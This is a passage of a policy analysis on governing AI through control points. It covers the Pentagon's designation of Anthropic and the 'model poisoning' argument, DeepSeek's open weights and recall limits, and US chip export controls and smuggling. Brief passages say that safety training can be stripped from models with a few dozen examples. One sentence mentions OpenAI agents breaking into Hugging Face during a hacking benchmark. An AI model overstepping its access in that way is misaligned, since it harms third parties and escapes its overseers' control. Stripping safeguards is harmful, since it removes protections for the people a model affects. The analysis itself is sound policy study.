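As far as Horowitz knew, the Pentagon was not asking for weapons run by language models. If he was right, the argument was mainly about who had the right to decide. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on 24 February that no vendor would hold a veto over the department, and gave them until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. They refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which can exclude it from defence contracts. The department, not Anthropic, controlled the installed models, so it could remove Claude on its own schedule.

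### The government's evidence

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the main document behind the designation, a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. In it, he warned that the company might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat, and that the model might contain hidden backdoors. In a declaration on 17 March, he repeated that Anthropic might well alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

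A week later he filed another declaration that left this claim out and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers then told the California court that Anthropic's access to a running model was not the department's "true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliberately put something harmful into a future version.

Anthropic had meanwhile answered the original claim, telling the federal appeals court in Washington on 22 April that it has no access to Claude after the department deploys it and no switch to turn it off (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*).

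The poisoning theory is harder to dismiss, because tests sample a model's behaviour and could miss a harmful response that only a rare prompt triggers. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, accepted that many defence technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. But she saw no evidence that Anthropic was more likely to do so than the others. The department could also protect itself by keeping the version it had already tested.

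As some evidence of Anthropic's attitude, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, its leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions. That is a real concern for a commander, who can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But the call would have been for permission under the contract. Claude Gov would have kept responding to prompts whether or not anyone called, unless its training led it to refuse.

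### Two courts and two statutes

The government designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the first law concerns an "adversary" who might secretly sabotage a system, not a supplier who openly argues about contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing.

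The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington had seemed less sympathetic from the start. At a hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September the same two judges upheld the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers "any person" who might manipulate a product.

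*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that Anthropic manipulates Claude "with noble intentions". Katsas considered manipulation a certainty, not just a risk, because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.

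According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, apparently the CDC, and that Anthropic had claimed a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate in combat. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the second law as also requiring malicious intent.

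This evidence only weakly supports a fear about Claude Gov, because the refusals came from a commercial model that Anthropic had not adapted for government work. On the disputed operation, Lin found that the record did not show what the executive's question to the contractor had been about. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the department, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection. Still, the majority was right that a developer can limit what a model does by training it before delivery, even with no access to it afterward. Anthropic could not switch Claude Gov off, but it had influenced how Claude Gov would respond to every request.

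On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company a week later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They warned that no company could promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case.

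Going into December, each side had won a ruling. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the California injunction stands but does not affect the designation under the second law. Defence contractors may still have to remove Claude from their work for the department.

### What each party had to gain

OpenAI announced its deal within a day of the government's break with Anthropic. It needed to persuade its staff and the public that it had not simply accepted what Anthropic had refused, so it had reason to describe its safeguards as strong. It claimed they went further than those in any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The public has seen only the parts of the contract that OpenAI chose to publish.

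Anthropic competes with OpenAI and gains if people think OpenAI's safeguards are weak. Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. Anthropic's interest does not make the gradient objection wrong, and the drone example supports the objection without relying on Anthropic's word.

Anthropic's denial in court that it could interfere with Claude is more credible than most statements a company makes in its own defence. The company had billions of dollars of revenue at stake, which gave it an obvious reason to deny this. But the denial also meant admitting that nothing technical prevented the military from crossing Anthropic's two red lines, which was awkward for a company that presents itself as unusually careful. The government had access to the systems and a strong interest in proving Anthropic wrong, yet it gave up the point.

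The government announced the designation before it wrote down its reasons, and then needed reasons that would survive in court. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends the designation without relying on Anthropic's motives, arguing that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or put conditions on important technology is a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

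This argument applies more strongly to OpenAI than to Anthropic. If OpenAI controls its safety stack as it says, it could block a request in the middle of an operation, which is what Michael feared from Anthropic. The department may have accepted this because it trusts OpenAI more, or because OpenAI agreed to let it use the models for all lawful purposes and Anthropic did not. The department may also have terms that prevent OpenAI from blocking anything the government considers legal, as The Verge's source claimed. In that case, the military has less to fear from OpenAI, but the classifiers can't enforce the red line on weapons when OpenAI and the government disagree about the law.

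## DeepSeek's open-weight models

Anthropic could not see or stop Claude inside the Pentagon's classified networks, but it knew who had the copy. DeepSeek, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, lets anyone download its models' weights, so it does not know who has copies. It also runs the same models on its own servers for people who use its app, website or interface for programmers. According to the model card for its V4 models (DeepSeek, 2026), hosted customers must accept its terms of service, while the downloads come under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and pass on the files for any purpose.

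DeepSeek controls which model its hosted customers get. On 10 September 2026, it introduced V4.1-Flash, retired the older V4-Flash from its service and sent requests for the old model to the new one (DeepSeek, 2026). Four days later it began redirecting requests for V4-Pro, its largest model, in the same way. People who had downloaded V4-Flash or V4-Pro could keep using them.

### What governments did about the app

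On 28 January 2025, soon after the DeepSeek app became popular, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind it how they handled personal data. They answered that they had not entered the Italian market, that EU data protection law did not apply to them, and that they had removed the app from Italian app stores.

The authority disagreed. Its order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), found that DeepSeek did offer its service to people in Italy, kept their data in China in breach of EU safeguards, and published its privacy policy only in English. The authority ordered the companies to immediately and definitively limit their processing of Italian users' data "in the context of the DeepSeek service". The Garante announced that it had blocked DeepSeek, but it had addressed the order to the companies, not to internet providers. When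 the authority checked that day, the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked for people who already had accounts.

None of this affected downloaded copies. If a firm in Milan runs the weights on its own server, DeepSeek receives no data from it and so has no processing to stop. The firm has its own duties under data protection law, but its customers' questions don't go to China. Someone who shared the authority's worry about Chinese servers could avoid them by running a downloaded copy.

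Other governments have banned DeepSeek from their own computers. ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* mentions bans in Texas, New York and Virginia, and in Australia, South Korea and Taiwan. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) followed with an order to federal civilian agencies, which was dated 26 July 2026 and became public in October. According to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies*, agencies must remove DeepSeek's products immediately and have 60 days to request exceptions.

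DHS's main concern was again the hosted service, which collects personal details and sends prompts to servers that Chinese authorities can access. It also warned that the models themselves might contain malware, but it cited security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which are not evidence about the weights.

Unlike the Italian order, the American one covers downloaded copies on an agency's machines. The government can enforce this because it owns and controls those machines. The order also extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems as rift*, but the government has much less control over its suppliers. A supplier may have put a DeepSeek model into a product under another name, or used one to write some of the code. Gabrielle Hempel, a strategist at the security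 company Exabeam, told ITPro that the challenge would be making such requirements clear and technically enforceable. The order does not cover private computers or personal use, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

### What it takes to run a copy

A machine that runs a model needs enough memory for the weights, plus working memory for the conversations in progress. For *n* weights that each take up *b* bits:

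memory in bytes ≈ n × b / 8 + working memory

Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. One trillion weights at 4 bits each need about 500 gigabytes, and 20 billion need about 10.

DeepSeek's models use only a small share of their weights at a time. V4-Pro, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights to produce each token. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, because the next token may need different weights and the machine has to keep all of them ready.

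| Model | Number of weights | Memory at 4 bits per weight | Memory at 8 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 285 billion | About 143 GB | 285 GB |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a lookup table | 374 GB | 748 GB |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 1,600 GB |

DeepSeek distributes V4-Pro with most of its weights at 4 bits and most of the rest at 8, so the actual file is somewhat larger than 800 gigabytes. The figures for V4.1-Flash come from the model card reproduced in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF*, a copy that a dubbing company uploaded to Hugging Face. The card seems to count the lookup table separately from the 552 billion parameters. If the 552 billion includes the table, the model needs only 276 gigabytes at 4 bits.

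Working memory used to be a serious obstacle for long tasks, because a model stores some data about every token it has processed. V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes per token for its main store, so a million-token document takes up less than 1 gigabyte. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much, or about 389 gigabytes for the same document.

V4-Pro is still beyond most people's equipment. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* gives a command for running it on four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips, and each would have to hold at least 200 gigabytes. Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025 has 32 gigabytes, so holding the weights alone would take 25 of them. V4-Flash is easier to run. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GGUF* offers a 4-bit version with instructions for running it locally and connecting it to an agent program. A workstation with plenty of memory could hold it, though it might run slowly.

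A single gaming graphics card can easily hold a model with 20 billion weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models at home, away from any monitoring by a cloud company. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and favours open weights.

### Running one copy and running thousands

One copy of the weights can serve many users at once, but only as fast as the chips can produce tokens. If *N* agents each use *r* tokens a second, and one server produces *S* tokens a second for all its users together:

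servers needed ≈ N × r / S

If a server produces 20,000 tokens a second and each agent uses 50, one server can run 400 agents. Ten thousand agents would then need 25 servers, and a million would need 2,500. The roughly 1,200 agents that shared a message board during OpenAI's breach would need only three. Someone with too few chips to offer a mass service can therefore still have enough to run a dangerous group of agents.

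*S* depends heavily on the chip. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published figures from its service at a busy time of day, comparing Huawei's Ascend 950DT with an unnamed competitor. Each user of V4.1-Flash received about 138 tokens a second from the Huawei system and 239 from the other. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* reports that the industry generally believes the competitor is Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

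The income from each chip is a better guide to *S*, because a chip serves many users at once. At the same prices, a Huawei chip brought in about 118 yuan an hour and its competitor about 318, or 2.7 times as much. If both handled a similar mix of requests, the competitor's total output was also about 2.7 times as high. In the example, an operator who needed 25 servers with the faster chip would need 68 with the slower one. The slower chip isn't necessarily a worse buy. Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* points out that DeepSeek did not disclose what the chips or their electricity cost.

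The formula counts only the tokens a model writes, but agents read far more than they write. The average request in DeepSeek's figures contained about 98,000 tokens of input. DeepSeek had already processed 97.2% of that in earlier requests and could reuse the results, which left about 2,700 new tokens to read. An operator running a downloaded copy on a less efficient system would get less out of the same chips. DeepSeek has published the software it uses to run the model on Huawei's chips, which should help other operators catch up.

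DeepSeek itself does not have enough chips to meet demand. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports that V4.1-Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens in one week of November through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That is about 98 million tokens a second, including those the model read. On 16 November DeepSeek began limiting free users' conversation length and daily use to free computing power for paying customers. A month earlier its servers had been unreachable for about five hours, and some experts blamed a lack of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. DeepSeek's chip supply depends partly on how many Nvidia chips it can get under US export rules.

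Controlling chips can therefore limit how much people use a model whose weights are free, but not what they use it for. Large operators are easier to find than small ones. DeepSeek invites customers planning to use 2,000 chips to contact it, and those who do so identify themselves to the company, but people can run a small model on a gaming card without DeepSeek's help.

### How far DeepSeek trails the closed models

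DeepSeek's model card for V4.1-Flash compares the model with Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives some idea of how well an open model can substitute for a closed one. The scores are percentages.

| Test | V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 90.6 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
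| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (a later version) | 31.2 | 51.8 | 39.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, without tools) | 36.8 | 56.3 | 44.5 |
| ExploitGym (exploiting software flaws) | 15.3 | 22.1 | 33.7 |

V4.1-Flash matches the closed models on the first two tests and is well behind on the other three. Terminal-Bench 2.1 no longer distinguishes the three models well, because they all score around 90%. On the later version, where scores are further from the maximum, Opus 5 leads by more than 20 points. DeepSeek published these figures to promote its own model, and it left out Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had put back on sale in July. The gap to the best closed models is therefore probably wider than the table shows.

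How far open models trail in hacking depends on the attacker's task. On ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, V4.1-Flash scored less than half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. DeepSeek's earlier V4-Pro and V4-Flash scored only 5.4% and 1.8%, so V4.1-Flash narrowed the gap considerably. On CyberGym, another security test, V4.1-Flash beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 88.1% to 84.5%.

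Models that run on smaller machines also quickly gain the abilities of larger models. V4.1-Flash came out less than five months after the first version of V4-Pro and needs less than half the memory, yet it did better on every agent test for which DeepSeek gives both scores. The smaller model stores less factual knowledge, however. Before their final training, V4.1-Flash answered 42.3% of the questions correctly on a test of short factual answers, against 55.2% for V4-Pro.

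V4.1-Flash is still about twelve times too big for a 32-gigabyte gaming card. But the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen fast. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024. That estimate tracks the price of using a model, so it is only indirect evidence of how soon today's best performance will fit on a home computer.

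### Safeguards after a download

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets none of the hosted version's safeguards except the refusals trained into the weights, and can remove those with further training.

Removing a model's safeguards takes little effort. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in 2025 that a few dozen training examples could do it within minutes, and judged that the available techniques for making models resist such tampering were not good enough. Gomes cites these findings along with an earlier experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's customisation service, using only ten examples and less than $0.20.

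Gomes concludes from the experiment that restricting downloads does not address the real weakness, which is that anyone who can retrain a model can strip its safeguards, with or without the weights. But a company that offers retraining as a service can inspect the training examples, test the retrained model and refuse to run it, or delete it later if the checks missed something. Nobody else can do this to a model that someone has altered at home, and that person can share it.

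Under the Commission's guidelines, people who modify a model take on a provider's duties under the AI Act only if the modification is significant. Removing safeguards takes far too little computing to count as significant. Other laws may still apply to what people then do with the modified model.

### What a recall could achieve

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

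The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not separately for models. Withdrawal is any measure to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. This makes sense for a product like a car, which the owner no longer has after returning it, but someone who returns a file can keep a copy.

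| Where the model is | What DeepSeek could do if the Commission asked | What would be left |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service | Refuse requests from the EU or switch the model off | At most, users who hide their location |
| DeepSeek's official download pages | Delete the files | Every copy that people have already made |
| Copies that others have uploaded | Ask the websites to remove them | Copies on sites that refuse, and copies that nobody recognises |
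| Users' own machines | Publish a warning | Every copy whose owner ignores the warning |

DeepSeek offers its V4 weights through two download sites, Hugging Face and the Chinese site ModelScope. Hugging Face could delete the files, block European visitors or make people identify themselves before downloading. Requiring identification would give investigators a list of people who downloaded the weights from the site, but not of those who got a copy from someone else. If only Hugging Face acted, people could still download the weights from ModelScope.

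The copies on Hugging Face are also hard to track. AMAImedia made its version of V4.1-Flash from another user's version of DeepSeek's original, which the licence allows. A site can find exact duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints of the files, but converting the weights from 8 bits to 4 or training them further changes the fingerprint. By 2025, according to Gomes, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and users were increasingly uploading altered versions of existing ones.

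A site would have to act very quickly to keep a model from spreading. V4-Pro's 800 gigabytes take less than two hours to download over a connection of 1 gigabit a second.

A recall would still have some effect on law-abiding users. A European hospital or bank that learned of the recall would probably stop using the model, because it answers to supervisors and could find another supplier. Someone using the model for fraud would have no reason to stop. The Commission could therefore end much of the ordinary use of a downloaded model, but very little of the use that worried it most.

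It may also be hard to show that a model like V4.1-Flash is dangerous enough, because its training probably fell short of the 10^25 operations above which the Act presumes a systemic risk. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight per token. V4.1-Flash uses up to 16 billion weights at a time and trained on 45 trillion tokens:

6 × 16 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10^24

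That is less than half the threshold, although the estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning that followed and some other calculations. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, and Article 93 does not limit recalls to models in that class. But it would have to make its case without the presumption. DeepSeek might also respond, as it did to Italy in 2025, that European law does not apply.

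### The case for releasing weights anyway

Since nobody can reliably undo a release, the main decision is whether to publish the weights. Supporters of openness argue that outside researchers can study a model properly only if they have the weights, and that a few companies should not control a technology that everyone depends on. The European customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 overnight in June 2026 would have kept access to a model that ran on their own servers.

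Gomes argues that this matters most in poorer countries. He cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who found that only 39 countries had public cloud data centres and only 30 had ones with AI chips. The other countries can either rent a foreign company's model, which sends their data abroad, or download a small model that runs on ordinary servers.

He also argues that restricting weights can make people less safe. If governments cut off open models without offering an alternative, he expects users to turn to foreign providers, unauthorised tools and smuggled chips. Officials would then know less about how people use AI, and the danger might be no smaller. As evidence, he cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using public AI tools against the rules, and an American case against a network that smuggled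 at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

Both examples show that people evade bans, but neither concerns open weights, since the employees were using public AI services and the smugglers were selling chips. Open weights also do little to keep AI use visible, because someone running a model at home leaves no record with any provider. Gomes accepts that the openness that gives countries independence also lets people remove safeguards. He proposes building controls into the chips, but concedes that older chips without them would stay in use for years.

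His argument is stronger for models that add little to what people can already download. If a government bans one such model, criminals can use another, and honest users lose a tool. His argument is weaker for a model that can do something dangerous that no open model can. Holding back that model's weights for even a few months gives defenders time to fix the weaknesses it can find. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview for this reason.

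DeepSeek adopted a similar rule on 3 December 2026. It now decides separately whether to offer a model through its service and whether to publish the weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). Before publishing weights, it will test the model with the service's filters switched off, because people who download the model won't have them. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

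*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that the requirements depend on how the model compares with its rivals in each of these areas. If the model is weaker than the best open-weight model, DeepSeek can publish it after a standard safety assessment. If it is at least as strong as the best open-weight model but weaker than the best closed ones, it needs further analysis and approval from an internal ethics committee. If it matches or beats the best closed models, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety.

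This puts the strictest check at the one point where DeepSeek still controls every copy. But the committee consists mainly of DeepSeek's own staff, and the company has a commercial interest in releasing models that developers want. The threshold also rises each time any company publishes a stronger open model, so DeepSeek can then release a more capable model than before with only the standard assessment. If several companies used the same rule, one careless release would make it easier for all the others to follow.

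## US limits on China's access to AI chips

DeepSeek can give its weights away, but it still needs chips to train its next model and to run its own service. Since 2022 the US government has tried to limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can use, in the largest attempt so far to govern AI through hardware. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, has no access to the Chinese models and usually can't tell what a chip is running.

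### The rules since 2022

The first controls, in October 2022, restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make its own. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reinforced them a year later, and in December 2024 extended them to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the 2024 rules are meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

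In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the rule covered both chips and the weights of certain closed models. The Trump administration decided in May 2025 not to enforce it, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported at the time.

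In December 2025 the administration relaxed the limits by agreeing to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a data-centre chip one generation older than its Blackwell chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS previously presumed it would refuse a licence, but it now reviews each application for the H200 and less advanced chips on its merits. Those would include the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to China to half the number that US customers receive, and require buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

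By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. In August, Nvidia described its revenue from Chinese data centres as close to zero, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Its sales of less advanced chips to the region were $2.4 billion in the three months to October, according to a report by Eastland in Business Standard. Much of that may therefore have come from chips for uses other than data centres, and it is unclear how much came from the H20.

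In November 2026 BIS issued a new rule that formally ended the Diffusion Rule, restricted shipments to several countries in South-East Asia and elsewhere, and set the first general limit on renting chips to Chinese companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule took effect on 19 November and also removed the control on model weights, which BIS had never enforced.

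| How a Chinese company might get computing power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buy Blackwell or newer chips | BIS still presumes refusal |
| Buy H200s | A licence is possible, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Buy through a subsidiary outside China | Needs a licence, as for the parent company |
| Buy from a dealer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The dealer needs a licence to import the chips, unless it belongs to a US company |
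| Rent chips abroad | The data centre's supply needs a licence above a set amount of computing power |

### Using a chip without importing it

A Chinese developer can train a model without owning the chips or bringing them into China. It can rent computing time in a Malaysian data centre, for example, then send its code and data over the internet and download the trained weights, while the chips stay where the importer told the US government they would be.

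For years BIS did not treat remote access to chips as an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity falls outside the export rules, because the provider sends the user no "commodity, software, or technology". Existing rules did apply if a Chinese company bought the chips, or if it used more than half of a data centre's computing power. A Chinese company could therefore rent 40% of a large data centre without breaking those rules.

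BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary also needs a licence to receive advanced chips. According to Quartz (2026), it had been unclear whether the requirement covered Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia. The guidance concerns receiving chips, however, and a company that only rents computing power does not receive any.

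MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, citing press reports, wrote to the Commerce Department that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* summarises a New York Times report on a data centre due to open in Malaysia in 2027. It will hold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, and the New York Times expects it to supply a Chinese technology giant.

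The November rule sets its limit in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

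The rule also applies to chips that left the United States long ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the operator of a foreign data centre needs permission for the change of use if it starts renting installed chips to Chinese companies above the limit. Operators that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The limit covers access through intermediaries, and BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share their work "as a unified whole".

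Enforcement depends on identifying a data centre's customers. Suppliers must check who owns those customers, and if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a violation. Sellers of Claude accounts have already got past identity checks. A Chinese company looking for 1,000 chips has much more money to spend on concealment than those sellers, though it also leaves more records of contracts and payments.

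BIS may also lack the legal power to regulate renting chips. It had supported a bill that would give it this power, the Remote Access Security Act, but WilmerHale points out that Congress has not passed it. BIS says the rule brings limits on remote access into line with those on physical shipments, and the release from BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement about authorship as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

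### Megaspeed's chips, owners and customers

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia. It bought $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade. US investigators suspect that some of the chips went to China.

Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) gives the official timeline. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed the chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so their suppliers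 need licences that BIS will normally refuse.

Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that Commerce based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any diversion had occurred.

| Question | What the public record establishes | What remains suspicion or allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns Megaspeed? | Its owner is Swiftdata, another Singapore company | C4ADS thinks the ultimate owners may have ties to China |
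| Where are the chips? | Megaspeed imported them into South-East Asia | Some may have gone on to China |
| Who used them? | Commerce listed a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba along with Megaspeed | Chinese companies may have had access that US rules did not allow |
| Did Megaspeed break the law? | The US government had announced no charges by late November | The criminal investigation continues |

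Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and follows US export rules. Alibaba calls the listing of its subsidiary a mistake and denies that the subsidiary ever diverted restricted chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. Some US officials also suspect that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who had a personal relationship with Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, worked for Chinese intelligence. This would not show where the chips went even if it were true, and officials disagree about the evidence. The attorney general has said investigators reached no conclusion, and Beijing rejects the claim.

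A customer in Hangzhou can use chips that are owned by a Singapore company and located in Malaysia without any smuggling. An inspector who visits the building can count the chips, but needs the operator's customer records to learn who is using them. Before November 2026, a Chinese tenant using less than half of the data centre's capacity would probably have been within the law, and even a perfect count of the chips would not have revealed it.

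Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, argues that listing Megaspeed has no effect. According to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), he objects that Commerce left out a provision that extends US rules to chips made abroad, as most of Nvidia's are. He may be overstating this, because the November rule separately requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where all seven companies are based.

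### How many chips reach China illegally

C4ADS searched Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company registers for evidence of chip smuggling. It reported in September 2026 that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, from sellers who bundled the chips into larger contracts. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

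The universities paid an average of about $30,000 per chip. At that price the 50 shipments contained roughly 450 chips, which brings the total C4ADS documented to about 500. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

US prosecutors allege far more. They have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling "billions of dollars" worth of semiconductors. If that means at least $2 billion, it would buy at least about 67,000 chips at the same price of $30,000 each. The true number could be lower, because the charges are unproven and some of the money may have paid for other server parts, or higher, because some smugglers may not have been caught.

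The low figure covers the smuggling that researchers could find in public documents. The high one is more than 100 times larger and covers what prosecutors think they can prove. Neither estimates total smuggling. Both are well below the 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers by May, so a change in licensing policy could affect China's supply more than all the smuggling in these figures.

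### What Congress may add

Lawmakers hoped to tighten the controls through the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress had not passed by 4 December 2026. Eastland reports that congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to include three bills in the final text: the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking chips. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the three bills have a good chance of becoming law.

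According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe an updated version with a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. The bill would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the rules, which would make it harder for a president to relax them as Trump did with the H200. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the White House added provisions on Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres.

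The Match Act would limit sales of chipmaking machines to China. The US government would negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then apply American controls to their companies' sales. Lawmakers have softened the bill so that companies such as ASML could service restricted machines in China with US permission. Limits on machines take longer to work than limits on chips, but they are the main way to restrict the supply of Chinese-made substitutes.

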